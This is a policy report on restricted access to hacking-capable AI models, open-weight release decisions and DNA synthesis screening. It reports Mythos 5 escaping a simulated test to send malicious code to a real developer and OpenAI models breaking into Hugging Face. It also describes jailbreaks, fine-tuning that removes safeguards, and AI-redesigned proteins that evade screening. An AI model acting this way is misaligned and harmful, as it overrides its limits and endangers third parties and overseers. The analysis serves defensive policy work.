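Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argues that restricting Mythos "only buys time", since other companies will develop similar abilities. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. But the restriction gained little time, because OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.5 to vetted defenders by 9 June, two months after the Mythos announcement. GPT-5.5 took over AISI's first network as often as the original Mythos Preview had. Open-weight models were further behind, by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks in AISI's 2025 tests and by less in later tests.

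Defenders who owned their software used the time well. By 22 May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to the company's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

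Open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain, was much slower to benefit. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the apparent flaws that the model rated serious, and found that 91% were real and 62% were both real and serious. People then had to report and repair the flaws. The table covers flaws of every severity. Its May counts of reports and patches come from Anthropic's dashboard, as quoted on the Openwall mailing list (2026), and its later figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

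| | 22 May 2026 | Nearly five months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,500 |
| Patched, according to Anthropic's dashboard | 97 | 421 |

Maintainers patched 324 flaws in roughly 100 days, or a little over three a day. In May, Anthropic estimated that its scans had already found nearly 3,900 real and serious flaws. At that rate, patching those alone would take more than three years, far longer than any lead over rival developers.

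Even the patch count is uncertain. Garrity, who works for a company that sells data on software flaws, found only 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger, less than half the number on its dashboard. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. The real backlog may therefore be smaller than Anthropic thinks. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic had a decent reason to withhold the details, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. It usually waits 90 days, the industry convention, but the case for withholding details weakens as the months pass.

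Too few people were available to fix the flaws. Anthropic reported that several maintainers were overwhelmed and that some had asked it to slow down. Meanwhile, companies repairing their own code with a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A head start therefore helps defenders most when the organisation with access also controls the code and can pay staff to fix it. Anthropic later set aside $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits can pay for automating some of the checking and patching, but not for volunteers' work.

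### The US government's part

In spring 2026 the White House reportedly resisted Anthropic's plan to add 70 organisations to Project Glasswing. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this puts an intelligence agency in charge rather than a civilian regulator.

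A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware). The process is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licence requirement.

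Ten days later, on 12 June, the government issued a binding export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the directive gave no details of the security concern, and that a narrow flaw in the safeguards should not cause the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

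The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, the recall protected nobody from these particular abilities. The government has not published its own analysis, so the only detailed public account is Anthropic's.

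On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune (2026) had noted after the partial clearance that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. What Anthropic has disclosed is a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It also made four commitments:

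- to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards
- to tell officials quickly about serious ways around those safeguards
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same things. Agreeing on a scale in advance might have prevented the recall, or at least given the two sides specific criteria to debate.

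The episode is the clearest evidence so far that a developer can quickly withdraw a hosted model. But the withdrawal was indiscriminate, and defenders lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, although the directive did not cover the older Mythos Preview. A developer that had already verified its users' nationality could have complied without cutting off everyone, but it would have needed to collect identity documents from ordinary customers. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI in late June to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

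### Keeping a model or a discovery inside the company

A developer could avoid disputes over access by letting no outsider use the model. But shelving it entirely would not help defenders prepare if rivals will soon have the same abilities, and the company would still have to protect the weights from theft. Using the model only internally is more attractive because the developer can still use it for research.

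Restricting a model to internal use keeps it from malicious customers, but the model itself can still be dangerous. OpenAI was testing its models internally when they broke into Hugging Face in July. Even an expert outside tester can have trouble containing such a model. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5 went beyond a simulated exercise at AISI and submitted malicious code to a real software developer, who refused it. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* adds that the attempts failed and that AISI urged caution in interpreting them because its test design had encouraged the behaviour.

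Keeping the strongest model internal has other dangers. A company can use it to build the next one, which may speed up the development of dangerous abilities while the public and most regulators know little about it. Outside researchers cannot find the model's faults, and the company alone has an ability that could give it great power over competitors or even governments. Internal-only use therefore needs its own safeguards, such as independent evaluators inside the company and a duty to tell a regulator what the model can do. Without these safeguards, internal-only use may be more dangerous than carefully restricted access.

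Sometimes the danger lies in what a model discovers rather than in access to the model. If a model under internal test found a mathematical weakness in widely used cryptography, for example, the developer could warn the government and withhold the method. Outsiders could not check the result, and the secrecy might not last. The method might fit in a few pages, and although the company could withdraw access to a model, it could not take the method back from someone who had read it. Another company with a similar model might find the same weakness. As with Mythos, withholding the method would help only if banks, governments and software makers used the delay to replace the weak cryptography, and they might have to do so without knowing exactly what was weak.

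### Who decides, and who can object

Access to the best security models is commercially valuable. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, according to Axios. The launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, and a competitor without access might have been unable to match them. Just Security says that schools, hospitals and utilities without access may have to move their systems to the few large companies that have it. Under the June order, officials are supposed to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models. If they do, that would ease this problem.

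States can also lose access. The defence think tank RUSI argues in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the June directive showed allies they could lose a frontier model overnight. It expects them to build their own models or turn to open-weight ones, often Chinese. This would weaken restricted access, because neither Anthropic nor Washington can withdraw a model that runs on someone else's servers.

RUSI's main complaint is about accountability. It asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. It contrasts the US order with European law, where a public statute sets out the EU AI Office's power to demand access to a model. It also warns that without a common standard, each company has to bargain with the government alone and may find it hard to refuse. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*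 (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government finished its voluntary framework by August but has no plans to publish it. Only the companies that may take part know the details. According to The Next Web, the tests and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unpublished but not classified.

Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a published set of hacking tasks could show attackers what is feasible and which weaknesses the NSA knows about. Developers could also train a model to score just below a known threshold. For similar reasons, it makes sense to withhold details of unpatched flaws, and perhaps the names of small organisations with access, so that thieves don't know whom to target.

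None of this requires secrecy about who is eligible or how decisions are made. Anthropic has published detailed evidence requirements for Red Team Access since October, apparently without making the programme unsafe. That answers part of the complaint RUSI made in June. But a rejected applicant's only recourse is to reapply to the same company after seven days, and the government's role in each Specialized Access decision remains largely hidden.

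Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers and certify which models belong in each. These bodies would have less commercial interest in the result than a developer. But they could be slow, and a three-month appeal is useless if the lead over rivals is only two months. The rules for choosing the first users therefore need to be set before the next such model exists. They could require written reasons for refusals and a reviewer with security clearance who can overturn a decision within days. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and applicants for access to its models could reasonably ask Anthropic for the same.

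## Deciding whether to publish a model's weights

Anthropic could disable Fable 5 for everyone in June because people used it through a service the company controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this power permanently, since anyone can then download the model, change it and pass it on. Withholding weights is reversible because the developer can publish them later.

### What publication gives and what it removes

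An organisation with its own copy of a model can use it without sending data to the developer, which matters to a hospital handling patient records. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that users can adapt the model to their own tasks, and that some safety research is impossible without the weights. Users also don't depend on a single supplier. A company that relied on an open-weight model could have kept using it during the 18 days when Fable 5 was unavailable.

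Open-weight models can also be much cheaper, which benefits attackers as well as other users. A long attempt to attack one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Countries with few AI chips have the most to gain from published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a count showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. A government elsewhere can't train a frontier model, but it can download a small open-weight model and run it on ordinary servers.

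In exchange, the developer loses the ability to monitor use, block requests, ban users or recall the model. It can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Training a model to refuse still has some effect after publication, though often not much. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

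*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too. It cites an experiment in which researchers removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten training examples and spending less than $0.20. But a company that runs such a service can inspect the examples, test the altered model and close the account. The experiment is a good reason to guard fine-tuning services, but it doesn't show that publishing the weights makes no difference.

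### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights is the harm it adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. A model that explains a poison no better than a library book has almost no marginal risk on that subject, even if its answers look alarming.

Marginal risk also depends on what other developers are about to publish. Suppose an ability would cause $10 million of extra damage a month, and a rival will publish an equally capable model in three months. Publishing now then adds about $30 million of damage in total, because the ability would be available anyway after that. This assumes that the release doesn't help the rival publish sooner. Average monthly damage is also a poor measure of a danger such as a pandemic, because a single one could be catastrophic.

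The concept's main weakness is that small steps add up. If each new open model is 5% more useful to attackers than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its release changes little. After ten releases, though, the best open model is 63% more useful to attackers (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit that it will not cross, even if its rivals have come close to that limit.

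### A release decision in order

OpenAI applied both kinds of test in August 2025, before it published gpt-oss-120b. It first tested the most dangerous version of the model that an attacker could plausibly make. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. These copies, which OpenAI did not release, still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" threshold in both fields.

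OpenAI then compared the model with open-weight models that were already public. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology evaluations, at least one of them scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models but would not increase them substantially. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

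The test is fairly convincing because OpenAI's training tools were probably better than those of most attackers. However, OpenAI designed the test, set the threshold and judged the result, and it had an interest in releasing the model. The result also reflects the techniques of August 2025, and the weights will remain available as techniques improve. A developer should therefore publish weights only if the fine-tuned model falls well short of the threshold.

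A third step, which OpenAI's two questions leave out, is to estimate how ready defenders are. For cyberattacks, the developer could ask how many serious flaws remain unpatched and how quickly updates reach users. For biology, it could ask whether suppliers would notice a dangerous order and how soon a treatment could be available. The developer needs this estimate before it can sensibly choose whether to publish the model, delay it, publish a weaker version or withhold it, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

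Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company first gave access only to selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the weights followed after two weeks of safety evaluation. Two weeks may be enough to find an embarrassing fault in a model, but is much less than the 90 days software makers conventionally get to repair a single flaw.

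Z.ai also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. The percentages matter mainly for unskilled attackers, since skilled ones can fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

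Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights on 4 November. The model is a further-trained version of the open-weight Kimi K3, so the reduction must have come after pretraining, and abilities suppressed at that stage are the easiest to restore. The natural check would be to fine-tune the model as an attacker would, as OpenAI did, and see whether the ability returns.

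### How far behind open-weight models are

Defenders need to know how long it takes for a closed model's abilities to appear in an open-weight one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on an index of general benchmarks. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

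For cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate index built from hacking tests. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The lag of six to seven months is the time from those two releases to mid-October. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

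The two figures differ partly because the analysts measured the lag at different times. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about seven weeks by mid-October, so its lag at release was closer to five months.

The remaining difference of about three months has several likely causes. Barry's figure predates the release of K3.1 Pro's weights. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, which can make the lag look shorter than it is. In April, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

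How far open models appear to lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. For example, Axios reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a public test of finding known flaws. But AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and trailed the leading models.

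AISI avoids some of these problems by running the same attacks on open and closed models itself, and it reports the lag at release. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds a result from December. The lag in the last row below is calculated from the two models' release dates.

| Source and subject | Open-weight model | Closed model or models at a similar level | Lag |
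|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 months (2 at release) |
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best models since January 2026 | Various | 4 months on average |
| Barry, cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months (about 5 at release) |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months at release |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months at release |
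| AISI, newer simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months at release |

None of these figures applies to biology, where a much longer or shorter lag is possible.

### A capability first restricted in April

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected defenders. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that similarly capable models in the hands of malicious actors "have now arrived", and pointed to GLM-5.3. Their claim was slightly early by Epoch AI's index, on which GLM-5.3 was five points below Mythos Preview.

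Kimi K3.1 Pro is a clearer match. AISI tested it on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones, and it did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Mythos 5 is the successor to Mythos Preview, so the ability that Anthropic restricted in April was very probably available for download by 4 November, just under seven months later. Moonshot's reduction of exploit writing did not prevent this, though the model might have done better without that reduction.

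Many defenders needed more than seven months. By about the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, open-source maintainers had patched only a small fraction of the flaws that Anthropic's scans had found.

Patching also carries a risk, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI researchers tested this offline by giving GLM-5.3 recent Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the model built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, without human input. The attacks could steal files from anyone who visited a malicious web page. The researchers could not do the same with Chrome. Defenders therefore need to find flaws first and also get fixes installed soon after publishing them. Quick installation is much easier for a browser that updates itself than for an old router.

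The damage so far is hard to assess. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued after GLM-5.3's release that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. A rush of disclosures of critical flaws followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" is the right word. He notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. A rise in disclosures may also mean that defenders are finding more flaws before attackers use them.

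### Stopping the spread or preparing for it

Some people want to keep the most dangerous models from spreading at all. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues for keeping them from terrorists and other rogue actors. The argument is strongest where a single successful attack could kill millions of people. A few developers can withhold such a model, but if it were published, every hospital and water company would have to prepare for its misuse.

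The other side considers spread inevitable. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that a given ability gets cheaper to develop every year, so a ban has to cover more people and become more invasive. She proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the time between an ability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability, to strengthen society's defences. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), Uren applies similar reasoning to hacking and agrees with Western cybersecurity agencies that organisations must prepare now.

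In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call for resilience. They would put most defences outside the model, such as filters that catch fraudulent email whoever wrote it. They fear that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and leave society unprepared when one model leaks.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that restrictions may push users towards smuggled chips and unmonitored services. It cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is decent evidence about office workers but weak evidence about attackers, who would avoid monitored services anyway. The paper proposes controls in chips to make openness safer, but these are among the least developed tools available.

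The two sides disagree less than they seem to. An adaptation buffer exists only because the leading developers don't publish the weights of their best models. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, there would have been no buffer for its abilities, so those who favour resilience also need some withholding at the frontier. Those who want to stop the spread have to accept that one developer's refusal to publish currently gains only months unless other developers also refuse. Both sides therefore have reason to give defenders early access and to measure how long the buffer lasts.

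They differ mostly over how quickly defenders can adapt. If defenders need two months to make repairs and have six months before open release, the release may do little extra harm. If repairs take three years, someone has to delay the release or speed up the repairs. Large software companies are closer to the first case, and volunteer-run projects are closer to the second. Biological defense may be harder still, because nobody can send people an update that makes them immune. A person could consistently rely on preparation for most hacking skills and oppose any open release of a model that substantially helps people make a pandemic virus.

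People also disagree about who benefits from the buffer. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Mythos' restricted access and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. This is a fair criticism of a programme that reached large companies first. But a wider vetting programme could address it without giving attackers the tools at the same time, as publishing the weights does.

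### When the leading open models come from another country

The best open-weight models are Chinese, which limits what American law can do about them. If, in October, the United States had banned the publication of models with strong hacking skills, attackers could still have downloaded GLM-5.3 and, a few weeks later, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The ban might have stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, but Ergo is about three months behind K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure, so losing it would have hindered attackers very little. It would also have left American users without a domestic option.

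A national ban matters much more for models that are more capable than any public model. If an American company published its best closed model, the gap between closed and public models would disappear immediately, whatever China did. The leading American companies show no sign of wanting to do this, but a law would bind a company that changed its strategy or fell behind and wanted attention. A country can also try to slow foreign developers by limiting their access to chips or making distillation harder. These measures lengthen the gap without affecting models that are already public.

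American law could also restrict who uses Chinese models. Congress could, for example, bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and fund American open models to replace them.

These restrictions could reduce dependence on a rival country and the risk of hidden faults in important systems. A company that runs the model on its own machines doesn't have to send any data to China, but it still can't easily check the model's billions of weights for behaviour that someone planted. The restrictions would do almost nothing about misuse, because criminals can use the models without a federal contract. Building up American open models could even shorten the gap if they overtook the Chinese ones, so the American models would need the same tests after hostile fine-tuning.

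Only the Chinese developers, or their government, can decide whether the next Kimi or GLM model is published. Z.ai's two-week delay and Moonshot's reduction of exploit writing suggest these companies accept some responsibility for what they release, although neither measure was very strong. American and Chinese developers could agree on a common test of fine-tuned models and a minimum period of early access for defenders in both countries. This would be easier to negotiate than a ban on open weights, and developers could show compliance without revealing how they trained their models.

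## Screening orders for synthetic DNA and other dangerous materials

A company that makes DNA can refuse orders from people who have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though nobody can take the model back from them. A model can explain how a virus works, and the genomes of many viruses are already public, but causing an outbreak also requires physical material and difficult laboratory work.

In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook University showed why DNA suppliers matter by making infectious poliovirus from its known sequence and commercially available pieces of DNA, without any live virus to start from. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that one of the scientists called the work a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing". The paper also notes that there are many other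 ways to obtain a pathogen. Screening orders does not stop someone from collecting one from nature or stealing it from a laboratory.

### From order to refusal

Suppliers make DNA and RNA (together called nucleic acids) to order. The customer sends a sequence of nucleotides, the chemical letters of the genetic code, and receives molecules with that sequence.

A careful supplier first checks the customer. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes checks on who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated research is plausible. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name to order 78 letters of the smallpox virus's 185,000-letter genome, for delivery to a house in London. The reporter had taken advice on choosing a fragment that posed as little hazard as possible, but a supplier that had looked up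 the company or the address would have had reason to question the order. A chatbot can now write a convincing research plan, so a supplier should contact the institution itself rather than rely on documents from the buyer.

Software then compares the order with sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It checks both the DNA sequence and the proteins it would encode, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein.

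If the match is close enough, a human expert reviews the order. The expert checks whether the sequence also occurs in harmless organisms and whether the customer has a good reason to want it, as a vaccine laboratory may well have. If doubts remain, the supplier refuses the order and, where appropriate, reports it. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* explains that the government then has to find out whether a bad actor is behind the order. Reporting matters because a refused buyer can try another supplier.

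### Five hundred reviews

Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 legitimate orders and its software wrongly flags 0.5% of them. Its staff must then review 500 harmless orders. At half an hour each, that is 250 hours, or about six weeks of one person's work.

The supplier can reduce this burden by requiring a closer match before the software flags an order, but it will then miss more of the dangerous orders. The detection rates below are invented to show the trade-off.

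| Setting | False alarms | Harmless orders to review | Staff time | Dangerous orders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.1% | 100 | 50 hours | 80% |
| Middle | 0.5% | 500 | 250 hours | 95% |
| Strict | 2% | 2,000 | 1,000 hours | 99% |

If ten of the 100,000 orders were dangerous, moving from lenient to middle would catch 1.5 more of them on average, with about 270 extra reviews for each additional one caught. Moving from middle to strict would catch only 0.4 more, with 3,750 extra reviews for each. At $50 per review, that is almost $190,000 per additional dangerous order caught. This is very cheap if the order could have led to a pandemic, but the supplier pays for the reviews while everyone else gets most of the benefit.

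In 2009, a German industry group was preparing a code of conduct under which human experts would assess screening matches. Two of the largest manufacturers instead proposed a fully automatic check against a preselected list of dangerous sequences, which would be continually updated. Epstein and colleagues report that the automatic check was faster and cheaper but less comprehensive, and that its proponents withdrew it within months. Suppliers still face pressure to automate, because the price of DNA has kept falling while experts' time has not become cheaper.

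### What decides how much screening catches

Checking shorter sequences causes more false alarms, because they are more likely to occur in harmless organisms too. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the 2024 US framework initially set the minimum length for screening at 200 nucleotides and was due to lower it to 50 in October 2026. The chance of a false alarm also rises with the number of pieces in an order. If the software wrongly flags one piece in 10,000, an order of 50 pieces has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm. At one piece in 1,000, the chance is almost 5%, so 100,000 such orders would require nearly 4,900 reviews instead of 500.

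A buyer might also divide a dangerous sequence among several suppliers. The 2024 framework would have required each supplier to look for short pieces that someone could assemble into something dangerous, but a supplier cannot see its competitors' orders. In 2004 the geneticist George Church proposed a clearinghouse that would look for related orders across companies. The new US policy provides part of this by requiring screening services to report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, who could connect those orders but not ones that nobody flagged.

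Dividing an order is most useful to a buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, cite a count of more than 700 suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have screening that outsiders can identify. The largest suppliers commonly screen, so most orders may still be screened, but a malicious buyer can choose from the smaller ones.

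*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants enough secrecy that a bad actor cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. Secrecy matters because a buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen would never be caught. By comparison, if 80% of suppliers screened and each of those had a 90% chance of catching a dangerous order, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would be caught 72% of the time.

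Somebody also has to maintain the list of dangerous sequences that suppliers check orders against. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warned in 2024 that companies were compiling their own lists, so a sequence that one supplier refused to make might not be on another's list. A shared list fixes this, but every supplier that relies on it will miss any dangerous sequence it omits, so whoever maintains it has to update it quickly.

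Benchtop synthesisers let customers print DNA in their own laboratories without ordering from a supplier. The new US policy therefore requires these machines to block any job that an approved screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that the policy applies only to new machines, and that it encourages but does not oblige manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many already in use (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the magazine *Science*).

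### Tests of suppliers and of their software

Good screening software does not guarantee that suppliers will screen orders carefully. Epstein and colleagues describe a test in which 36 of 38 commercial suppliers failed to stop the testers' orders. That is a poor result for a safeguard that depends on suppliers refusing orders, though it doesn't mean the testers could have made a pathogen, since obtaining a fragment is only the first step of a complicated process.

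Screening tools do much better in trials on known threats, including natural sequences of concern cut into 50-nucleotide pieces. At least part of the problem therefore seems to be whether suppliers use such tools and how their staff respond to alarms. An unannounced order tests both of these as well as the software, which is all that a software benchmark tests.

AI could also make screening software less effective. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign dangerous natural proteins so that the new versions had very different sequences but were predicted to fold into similar shapes. The team then ran these versions through four screening tools. The tools look for resemblance to known sequences, so they did not detect the new versions reliably. The team worked with the tools' developers on updates that improved detection considerably,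 but the updated tools still missed some versions.

The proteins in that study existed only on computers, and a similar shape does not guarantee that a protein works. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler et al., 2026) cites a later study that tested this in the laboratory with harmless proteins. The laboratory study suggested that current design tools may not be able to make a protein that both works and differs enough to escape the updated software.

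Wittmann and colleagues, including much of the original team, then tested whether cutting the redesigned sequences into pieces would hide them. They cut 5,505 sequences of concern, most of them redesigned, into about 700,000 fragments of 25 to 200 nucleotides, and did the same with 1,036 harmless sequences. They counted a sequence of concern as detected if the tool flagged at least one of its fragments.

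Two of the four tools did about as well on fragments as on whole sequences, down to roughly 50 nucleotides. Another missed many dangerous fragments, and the last flagged too many harmless ones. Newer versions of both did better. The researchers scored the tools with a correlation coefficient, where 1 means every label is right and 0 is no better than chance. At 50 nucleotides, the scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. On this set of sequences, a tool that was equally accurate on dangerous and harmless ones would score 0.5 if it was right about 81% of the time and 0.8 if it was right about 94% of the time.

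These results are reassuring about splitting, but less so about redesign. Wittmann and colleagues included only redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had already flagged when whole, so the test left out those that were better at evading detection. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell screening software or DNA, but the team acknowledges that detection fell as the fragments became less like the natural ones, and that better design tools could make these screening methods ineffective.

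The proposed remedy is software that predicts what a sequence does, regardless of what it resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* recommends starting with toxins, the most tractable targets, before moving on to more complex functions. Wittmann and colleagues say that no such system is ready for use, and they doubt that a 50-nucleotide fragment always contains enough information to predict its function. When it doesn't, a supplier would have to rely on the customer's identity and other orders.

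### The law in December 2026

No US, UK or EU law yet requires every supplier to screen every order. The White House issued a new national policy on 5 November 2026, but it applies through research funding and does not take full effect until October 2027. The table draws on NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, Epstein and colleagues, and Mehta and Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026).

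| Rule | Status | Who has to comply | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US laws on listed pathogens and smallpox | In force | Anyone who makes, holds or transfers certain genomes or toxin genes | Criminal penalties; 25 years to life for making smallpox virus without authorisation |
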